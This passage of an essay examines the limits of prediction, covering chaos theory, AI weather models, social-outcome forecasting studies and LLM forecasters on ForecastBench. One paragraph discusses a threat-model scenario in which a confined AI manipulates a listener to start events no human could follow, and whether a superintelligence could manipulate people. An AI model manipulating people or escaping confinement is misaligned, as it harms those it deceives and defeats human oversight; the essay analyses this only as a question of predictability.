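These examples support the earlier point that a stronger analyst who only observes does not make anyone else's forecasts less accurate. If a machine with a memory of twelve symbols starts observing the repeating sequence alongside a person with a memory of three, the machine scores 0, and the person's best score remains 0.075.

The person can also predict better by using the structure the machine has found. With a printed copy of the block and 4 bits giving the current place in the cycle, she can predict the sequence forever. For the pseudorandom string, 128 bits and the program would be enough. If the structure takes billions of numbers to describe, she can't use the model herself and has to keep getting forecasts from the machine.

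All this assumes that observing the process does not change it, which is true of tides but not of a market where traders act on forecasts.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially, so an observer who knows the rules exactly can still lose track of what will happen. If the initial error is ε₀, the error after time t is about ε₀e^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast stops being useful when this error reaches Δ, the largest error that its user can tolerate. Setting ε₀e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives

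t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

This time is the prediction horizon. It depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so measuring ten times as precisely always extends it by the same amount, (ln 10)/λ, even though the eighth tenfold improvement may be far harder to achieve than the first.

Pinball shows how small these extensions can be. Take an idealised table on which the ball bounces without friction between round bumpers with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm. If the ball strikes a bumper a distance x away from the expected point, its direction changes by at least 2x/2 (in radians, with x in centimetres), because the surface is curved. Over the 5 cm to the next bumper, that turns into an error of at least 5x. The error therefore grows about fivefold per bounce, and the horizon in bounces is

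n ≈ ln(Δ/ε₀) / ln 5

A player who can locate the ball to within a millimetre and tolerate an error of 2 cm can predict ln 20 / ln 5 ≈ 1.9 bounces. A perfect physicist with unlimited computing power and the same measurement could predict no further. An instrument a billion times more precise would add ln(10⁹) / ln 5 ≈ 13 bounces. That precision is unattainable because a billionth of a millimetre is about a hundredth of the width of an atom, and at that scale heat keeps the surfaces of the ball and the bumpers moving.

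Other systems have a stricter limit. The formula holds only if errors of every size grow at the same rate, but in air and water small eddies change much faster than large ones, so tiny errors can grow faster than large ones. Suppose halving the initial error extends the forecast by five days the first time, two and a half days the second time, and half the previous gain each time after that. The total gain can never exceed ten days, however good the instruments become. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to small changes.

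### AI weather models and the two-week limit

Many meteorologists believe that this effect limits forecasts of a particular day's weather to about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are similar or a little longer. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would allow skillful forecasts up to about 15 days ahead in the middle latitudes. Experiments with much more detailed simulations put the limit there at 17 days, and at more than 20 days in the tropics.

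AI weather models seemed a good way to test the two-week limit on forecasts. These are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. For a longer forecast, the network's output becomes its next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who developed the theory behind the butterfly effect, and others had doubted that forecasting from past data alone could work well. One estimate put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years. Experts had badly underestimated how many useful patterns 40 years of data contained, at least for forecasts within the two-week limit.

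In 2023, Selz and Craig started an AI weather model many times from almost identical states and found that the forecasts diverged too slowly. In a physics-based model, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI model they grew slowly, and at the same rate however small they were. Selz and Craig later found the same behavior in AI models with quite different designs. Anyone who relied on these models to study the limit of weather prediction would wrongly conclude that better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely.

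Vonich and Hakim's result seems to directly challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. After they fitted the starting states to the next 14 days of weather, the average error at day ten was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the improvement was at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days, and the forecasts of large pressure patterns remained measurably better than the ordinary ones until day 33.

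These were hindcasts, in which the researchers used the later weather to choose the starting state. The fit couldn't simply have stored the answer, because a starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. But in the 32-day fits, the advantage disappeared within about five days after the fitted period. In the 14-day fits, it lasted until about day 30, roughly as expected for an ordinary forecast started on day 14 from a very good estimate of the weather.

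Vonich and Hakim also fed the fitted starting states into another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The error fell by only 21%, with the greatest benefit at day four, so much of the original gain must have come from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. They describe their work as proof that such starting states exist and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason for caution about using AI models to study the limit of weather prediction. They trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase traces of the past, much as stirring coffee erases the shape of the milk. Small errors also grow rapidly when programmers run the equations backwards. Yet the backward network had skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the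 future for the forward network.

They argue that coarse training data cause both the skill in both directions and the missing butterfly effect. The data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, where errors grow quickest. To test this, they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations for a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow variables forecast those variables well and lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on everything reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

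The same pattern appeared in the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which use different time steps. The version that advances 24 hours at a time had skill for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time had skill for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model. The one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so some of the decline in skill probably comes from its accumulated mistakes. The Lorenz 96 results are better evidence because the researchers could compare the networks with the true equations. The fully trained network matched the true rate of error growth fairly well, while the coarse network's rate was about eight times too low.

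If this explanation is right, AI models forecast large weather patterns well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without following the motions themselves. In the election example, too, a small model gave better forecasts by leaving out things that mattered. The explanation would also make slow error growth in an AI model weak evidence of slow error growth in the atmosphere. So far, AI models have produced better forecasts within the two-week limit, with much less computing, but these studies do not show that anyone can forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead using only what is known when the forecast is made.

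### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. Even a machine with as much thinking power, memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow would have some error in its measurements. Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of that error, even a huge reduction in the error would extend the machine's forecasts only modestly. At small enough scales, heat and quantum effects add errors that the machine couldn't remove.

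Chaos makes some feats of prediction impossible, however intelligent the AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a familiar kind of story in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly alters the listener's tone of voice in her next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow. If a link in that chain is chaotic, the AI can't calculate where the chain will lead.

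Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but that nobody knows whether chaos in the brain amplifies atomic-scale differences until they affect behavior. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behavior are inherently unpredictable for this reason, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. That seems too hopeful, since a manipulator only needs to predict which kinds of message tend to work, not exactly what someone will say.

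The essay also grants that averages can be predictable even when individual events are not. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time, though nobody can predict the next toss. A meteorologist can give the base rate of rain for a town on 4 July without knowing whether it will rain there on that day next year. For simple chaotic systems, a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people do. In more complicated ones, the averages can shift unpredictably, or the system can settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it started. An economy may well be more like these systems than like a coin, though direct tests on social outcomes are better evidence than the analogy.

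*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that it would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. It argues that if chaos made successful planning impossible, humans couldn't plan successfully either, but they do. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence would be only slightly more capable than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, and the reply finds no good reason to assume this. The history of AI weather models supports the reply's position, since the sceptics badly underestimated what a network could learn from 40 years of data. However, one success in meteorology doesn't show how much regularity remains to be found in politics.

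Heninger and Johnson themselves say that superintelligence might far outperform people at many tasks, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The essay is about what can be predicted, while the reply is mainly about what can be achieved.

The reply's other argument is that an agent doesn't have to forecast a chaotic system if it can control it. A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically when left alone. If a motor shakes its pivot fast enough, the pendulum can stay upright. This works without forecasting or measuring where the arms are, because the shaking itself makes the upright position stable. But it requires physical control of the pivot, which a machine that only analyses data doesn't have.

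Control can also make a system easier for other people to predict. Anyone who knows that the motor is running can predict where the pendulum will be in an hour, which even the best physicist couldn't do while it swung freely. But if the operator can choose among several stable positions, other people have to predict the operator's choice.

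## Tests of whether more data makes social outcomes predictable

Human lives and markets may be inherently hard to predict, or they may contain patterns that people have missed, as the atmosphere did. Several groups of social scientists have tested this by giving computer models far more variables than a person could weigh and measuring the accuracy of the forecasts. In the best-known tests, the models did only a little better than a simple formula.

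Such a result can have three explanations. The data may leave out something important, the methods may be too weak to find the patterns in the data, or the outcome may depend heavily on chance. A superhuman analyst would help most if the methods were too weak. It would need better data if something important were missing, and it couldn't help if the cause were chance.

### How R² measures accuracy

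Most of these studies score forecasts with R², which compares them with the crudest sensible forecast, the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared misses from always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse than that. An R² of 0.19 means the squared error is 19% smaller than the squared error from always predicting the average. The typical error is then only 10% smaller, because √0.81 = 0.9.

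For yes-or-no events, R² compares a forecaster's Brier score with the score of someone who always states the base rate. In the earlier example of a hundred events, the analyst who sorted them into two groups had an expected Brier score of 0.105, against 0.24 for the forecaster who said 60% every time. The analyst's R² is 1 − 0.105/0.24 = 0.56.

R² is especially useful for rare events, where Brier scores can make forecasts look better than they are. If 6% of families lose their homes, a forecaster who gives every family a 6% chance can expect an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.056. Her R² is 0, because her forecasts don't distinguish the families who will lose their homes from the rest.

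### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the child's birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. They also visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and eventually questioned teachers and the children. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used these records. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. About 73% of the values were blank, partly because families missed interviews and partly because the questionnaire skipped questions that did not apply to them.

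Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers gave entrants the outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest, most of which they used for the final scores. This was easier than a real forecast, because the teams could learn from other children who had already turned 15. Someone forecasting when the children were nine would have had to learn from an older generation and assume that the same patterns still held.

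In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for each of the other four outcomes. These figures slightly overstate accuracy, because the organisers picked the best of the 160 entries using the same families on which they scored it. In *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019) report that their winning entries for those three outcomes improved on predicting the average by 20% or less.

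The organisers also fitted a small regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a similar measure, when the child was nine. This model was only slightly less accurate than the best entry and more accurate than many others, so the thousands of other variables and the complex methods had added very little.

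The three yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because their base rates differed. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports rates in the training data of 23% for job training, 21% for a lost job and 6% for eviction. An R² of 0.05 for eviction lowers the Brier score from 0.056 to about 0.054. The teams made their largest errors on the families who were evicted, because nearly every forecast gave those families a low probability of eviction.

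### Were the methods too weak?

A single team's failure might reflect its own mistakes, but 160 teams are unlikely to have all made the same ones. Salganik and colleagues also report that, for every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because cautious forecasts stay close to the average and therefore to each other. If two well-calibrated forecasts of grades each had an R² of 0.19 but relied on completely unrelated information, the average squared gap between them would still be only 0.38 times the variance of grades. The average squared gap between either forecast and the actual grades would be 0.81 times the variance.

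A better clue is that combining the entries did not substantially improve accuracy. If the two forecasts had relied on unrelated information, combining them properly could have given an R² of 0.38. The teams had evidently found much the same patterns with different methods, so another standard method of 2017 probably would not have done far better on the same data. All the methods could still have missed a pattern that a superhuman analyst might find.

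Sara McLanahan, a sociologist and one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

### Interviews with the families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts of grades had failed. They began by splitting the error in two:

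expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Children who gave identical answers to all 12,942 questions would still differ in their grades. Irreducible error is the variance of grades within such groups. Learning error is the squared difference between the forecast and the group's true average, so it includes both the bias and variance terms of the earlier formula.

"Irreducible" error here is the error that no one, not even a superintelligence, could remove using only those survey answers. Someone who asked a better question could reduce it, so the term covers missing variables as well as chance.

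The researchers deliberately chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best entry had predicted. They also included some whose grades it had predicted well, and the person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the forecast. Several of the stories, told under invented names, involve events after the age of nine. Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school. In the term the survey asked about, he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a forecast of 3.15. After his mother banned him from the basement, his grades recovered.

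Other children had circumstances that the survey could have recorded but didn't. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Lola's average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. In Hennessey's case the survey included the right question, but the answer options were too coarse. At nine she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Her average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

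These stories call for some caution, because people can usually find a reason for a bad year once they know it was bad. We also can't tell from the stories of 40 families how much of the total error each kind of cause produced. But the stories are evidence against the idea that the survey overlooked a few powerful variables. What mattered was different in each family, and the researchers found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have helped much.

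Asking more questions may therefore not fix the problem. As in the election example, extra variables can raise the learning error when cases are few, and the teams knew the grades of only 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that allowed each pair of them to interact would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Data on more children would lower the learning error, but surveys that follow people for years rarely include more than a few thousand.

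Outside knowledge could take the place of more cases, because someone who already knew how childhoods work could say in advance which few combinations of answers matter. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge and think it unclear whether anyone ever will. A believer in superhuman analysis could reply that a superhuman analyst would have it, perhaps from reading millions of other life stories. The Challenge can't settle that disagreement. Even if the believer is right, a forecaster could not have used a theory of childhood to predict the term in which Charles would move to the basement.

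### Running the same market eight times

No one can measure the irreducible error in the Challenge directly, because no two families gave identical answers. To see how much depends on chance, researchers would have to run the same situation several times and compare the results, which is impossible with a childhood. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with a music market in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

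In one experiment, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, used a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

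A song's share of the downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. The differences between worlds grew in a second version, where the site made the counts harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of popularity. Songs that were popular with the independent group never did very badly, and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A later version of the experiment with 2,930 people from a rather different population gave similar results.

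A forecaster could not have used information about the songs or the public to predict in which world a given song would become a hit, because the songs were identical and the publics were random samples of the same people. The experiment therefore rules out two of the three explanations, at least for forecasters with only this kind of information, since neither better methods nor more facts about the music would have helped them.

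A simplified example shows how this kind of luck arises. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. If the first listener picks song A, its share rises to two-thirds, so the next listener will probably pick it too. The shares settle down in the long run, but song A is equally likely to end up with any share between 0 and 100%. Before the first listener chooses, the best forecast of song A's final share is 50%, which has an R² of 0. Once the songs have 100 downloads between them, using the current share as the forecast gives an expected R² of 0.98.

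An analyst who watches the early downloads can make very good forecasts without knowing anything about music. These forecasts are useful to a shop that has to order stock, but much less useful to a band deciding what to record.

An analyst who knew who would visit each world, in what order, and what each visitor liked could probably forecast better than one who knew only the general public's tastes, so some of what looks like luck is probably due to missing data. But the first few visitors matter so much that a small mistake about them could spoil the forecast.

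Salganik, Dodds and Watts expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where critics and advertisers also affect people's choices. That could make real hits harder to predict than the hits in their experiment. On the other hand, an analyst can find out a record company's advertising budget, and the experiment had no comparable information.

### A ceiling for predicting the spread of posts

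Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to measure the role of chance in success. They treated success as skill plus luck, where skill is everything stable about a product and its maker. If an analyst knew the skill perfectly, only luck would cause errors, and the analyst's R² would be the highest anyone could achieve before the event.

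"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" studied cascades, the chains of reposts that follow a post on Twitter, using 852 million posts from February 2015 that contained links. It used the first three weeks of data to train models and the last week to test them. Models that used only the content of a post had an R² below 0.05, meaning they explained less than 5% of the variation in cascade size. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted that person's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. This measure of past success alone did almost as well as all the variables together.

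Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is probably chance, but the scores alone do not show this. The best method was a random forest of only ten trees, and it represented the content with rough labels such as the website, the subject area and the topic of the headline. A system that understood the article and what people were arguing about that morning might find useful information that these labels leave out.

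They also simulated cascades so that they could know the skill exactly. In a network of 7 million imaginary users, each person who passed on a post could "infect" followers with a fixed probability, as in an epidemic. The researchers started 1,000 cascades from the same user with the same infectiousness and measured how much the sizes varied. They repeated this for 10,000 users and 800 levels of infectiousness, for 8 billion cascades in all.

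When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched the average cascade on Twitter, predictions made with perfect knowledge had an R² of 0.93. The highest possible R² fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, probably because the most infectious posts produce the largest and most variable cascades. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered R² further. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

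The ceiling on R² limits how much a superhuman analyst could improve on the best real model, which has an R² of 0.48. If the ceiling is 0.60, a perfect analyst's typical error would be only about 12% smaller than that model's, but if it is 0.93, the error would be 63% smaller. Which ceiling is closer to the truth depends on how well the simulation resembles Twitter, and Martin and colleagues call it a dramatic simplification. R² is also sensitive to a few enormous cascades, so a different measure might give a different impression.

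### Richer records and language models

The Challenge had thousands of variables but only 2,121 grades to learn from. Government records can cover far more people. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a neural network trained on Danish registers that cover millions of people over a decade. The researchers treated each life as a sequence of events involving health, work, income and home, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The network turns the whole sequence into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to predict outcomes as different as death and details of personality.

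Results with few variables look much worse. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, a 2026 paper, used basic social and demographic facts to predict how long individual people would live. The best of several machine-learning methods had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions lay between 76 and 82 years. Richer data may not explain the difference between the two studies, because they asked different questions. Estimating who is likely to die soon is easier than estimating a whole lifespan, because illness often comes shortly before death.

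A language model has since made progress on surveys that follow the same people over time. *LifeSentence* (2026) cut off each person's history at a random point and predicted the next event and the person's age when it happened. The model got both right 35.3% of the time, three times as often as the next-best deep-learning method and more than twice as often as the best of the other methods. When it got the event right, its age estimate was off by 1.15 years on average, compared with at least 1.78 years for the other methods.

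This is good evidence that weak methods had been part of the problem, at least for this task, because the rival methods used the same histories. It also weakens any argument from the Challenge that machine learning has little to add. But predicting someone's next event is easier than predicting grades six years ahead. There is less time for a father's death or a boy's move to the basement to change the outcome, and many events, such as finishing school, come in a familiar order. The model still got the event, the age or both wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and it did worse for people in their twenties, when a lot happens at once.

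Language models can also use information that does not fit into a questionnaire. In 2025, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reported that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. An essay might include details about Hennessey's home that a tick beside "not very close" left out. But the finding comes from a single generation in one country, and predictions that match those from genetic data may still be inaccurate.

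None of these studies tested a superhuman analytic system. LifeSentence's gains show that better methods can raise scores, so the Challenge's scores are not an upper limit. Music Lab's result is more likely to hold for such a system because it does not depend on the forecaster's ability.

### Individuals and totals

All of these scores concern individual people, songs or posts, but public life often depends on totals. A total can be predictable even when the individual cases are not, as with the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter cascades that had an R² of only 0.34 for individual posts. Yet among posts with the same predicted size, the mean actual size was very close to the prediction.

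Unlike coin tosses, people's fates are often not independent. Suppose each of 1,000 families has a 6% chance of eviction. If their fates are independent, the number of evictions will be between 45 and 75 about 95% of the time. But suppose instead that there is an even chance of a recession, and that the eviction rate will be 9% with a recession and 3% without one. Each family's chance is still 6%, but the number of evictions will be close to either 90 or 30. To predict which, a forecaster needs to predict whether there will be a recession, and knowing more about each family will not help much.

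Imitation can have the same effect as a recession, because it makes people's choices depend on one another. Visitors to Music Lab produced eight different charts from the same 48 songs. Fashions and bank runs are much harder to forecast than totals of independent events, such as the number of people in a town who will catch a cold next winter if there is no epidemic.

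## How accurately AI systems forecast events today

The models that predicted grades and reposts learned from thousands or millions of comparable cases. Nobody has that many cases for a question such as who will win Colombia's next presidential election, and much of the useful information is in news reports and other documents. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls forecasting from such material "judgmental", as opposed to "statistical". Until a few years ago only people could do it, but large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now can too. The best systems built on LLMs are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions whose answers become known within a few months.

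### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of one or more ordinary language models and a program, called a scaffold, that takes them through the steps of a forecast. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a system from the company Cassi AI that generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves recent documents and filters out the irrelevant and outdated ones. Several models make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

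Each forecast follows familiar steps. In the prompt it publishes for its own bots, the forecasting site Metaculus asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that can search and read web pages. The agents typically took five or six minutes per question. For each question, they looked at 50 to 300 search results, read 5 to 20 pages in full, and cost between 14 and 55 cents.

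A single run is unreliable. Alur and colleagues found that a run could miss a key fact, rely too much on the wrong base rate, or produce an odd forecast by chance. Developers therefore run the forecast several times and combine the results. Averaging helps for a simple mathematical reason. If fᵢ is the probability from run i, f̄ is the average of these probabilities, and o is the outcome, then

average of (fᵢ − o)² = (f̄ − o)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

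The last term can't be negative, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the runs score on average. Suppose one run gives 50% and another 90%. If the event happens, they score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the 70% forecast still scores 0.04 better than the runs' average. In the tests by Liptay and colleagues, the mean of four agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125, and the best single agent scored 0.130.

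Alur and colleagues tried to improve on the average of several runs' forecasts by having a model read them all and choose a final probability. This did worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches for facts that could settle them, and then makes a forecast.

The last step corrects a bias. Language models tend to stay too close to 50%, perhaps because of how developers train them to please users. Alur and colleagues use a correction called Platt scaling, which stretches the forecast p into a new forecast q:

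log(q/(1 − q)) = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b

The developers choose a and b to fit the outcomes of past questions. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, one of 20% becomes 11%, and one of 50% does not change.

Scott Alexander tested a finished product from the company FutureSearch for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked the system how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8, with a list of 212 sources. The reasons it gave were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work has failed, and few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check them before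 2040.

People can understand almost all of this, because the sources are documents they can read and the reasoning is in plain English, although the written reasons may not be what produced the forecast. The machines' advantage is mostly speed. A forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in his newsletter, Telling the Future, that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A year earlier, the forecaster had thought that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do, so a machine that can do the analysis needs less judgment. In Vinge's terms, this is much closer to "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast, than to "strong" superhumanity.

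### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison between machines and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel events. Dataset questions mostly test looking up numbers and working out base rates, which suits machines.

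The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so comparing their Brier scores directly would be unfair to whichever group had the harder set. ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty. In the main ranking, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forum, reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their market questions, while the market scored 0.1003 on the same questions. Their adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means the forecaster did exactly as well as the market.

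In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the best language model 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. Extrapolating the trend, it expected parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, four months before the expected date, the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall. The best of them, Cassi's, was also the first AI system that the institute could name to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

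The institute tested whether the overall results for Cassi's system and the superforecasters were compatible with equal accuracy and got a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions would also fail to detect a real difference. The institute wrote that the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead. It also warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

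### The human baseline from 2024

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally rely on both discussion and updating. Good Judgment also criticized the choice of questions. One "market question" was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is unlikely to matter to the company's clients.

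Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about age and teamwork is reasonable. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled. Updating matters less than the company suggests, however, because the AI systems also get only one forecast per market question.

The comparison also favors the humans because ForecastBench uses the median forecast of the whole group, which usually beats most of its members. A reader made this point in a comment on an earlier institute post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of superforecasters. That would not fully solve the problem today, since the best AI systems already combine several runs or models.

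The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any results by the start of December. A new round will be harder to interpret than the old one because top forecasters now use AI in their own research, so it will partly compare AI systems with people who use them.

### Forecasts close to the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench usually see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system could do well on market questions by repeating the price. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

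Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. Of these, 442 did reliably worse, and none did reliably better after adjustment for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because some entries will look good by luck. Dominus estimated that 90 entries might have been about as good as the market. If all 90 were exactly as good, about two would still pass an ordinary test for beating it. Two did pass, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

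Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its baseline in 2024, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had done well on many of the same questions.

The test was also stricter than it sounds, because it compared the forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. That price was ten days more recent than the one in the prompts and somewhat more accurate. About a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard beat the older price.

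ForecastBench also publishes its scores as an index, on which higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50 points. The institute ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. By Dominus's calculation, they typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have earned 70.9. So without the price, the basic models did barely better than always answering 50%, and with it, their forecasts were slightly worse than the price alone. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

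An AI system can reasonably use a good market price, as a sensible human forecaster would, but it should be judged on whether it adds information to that price. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. Their system did slightly worse than the market, but a blend of the two did better than the market alone, so the system must have had some information that the price lacked. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) found that general-purpose models added almost nothing across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added far more. That preprint is self-published and includes only one round of human forecasts. The two results may be compatible, since Alur and colleagues used a specialised system with a good search tool.

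Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the AI system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%.

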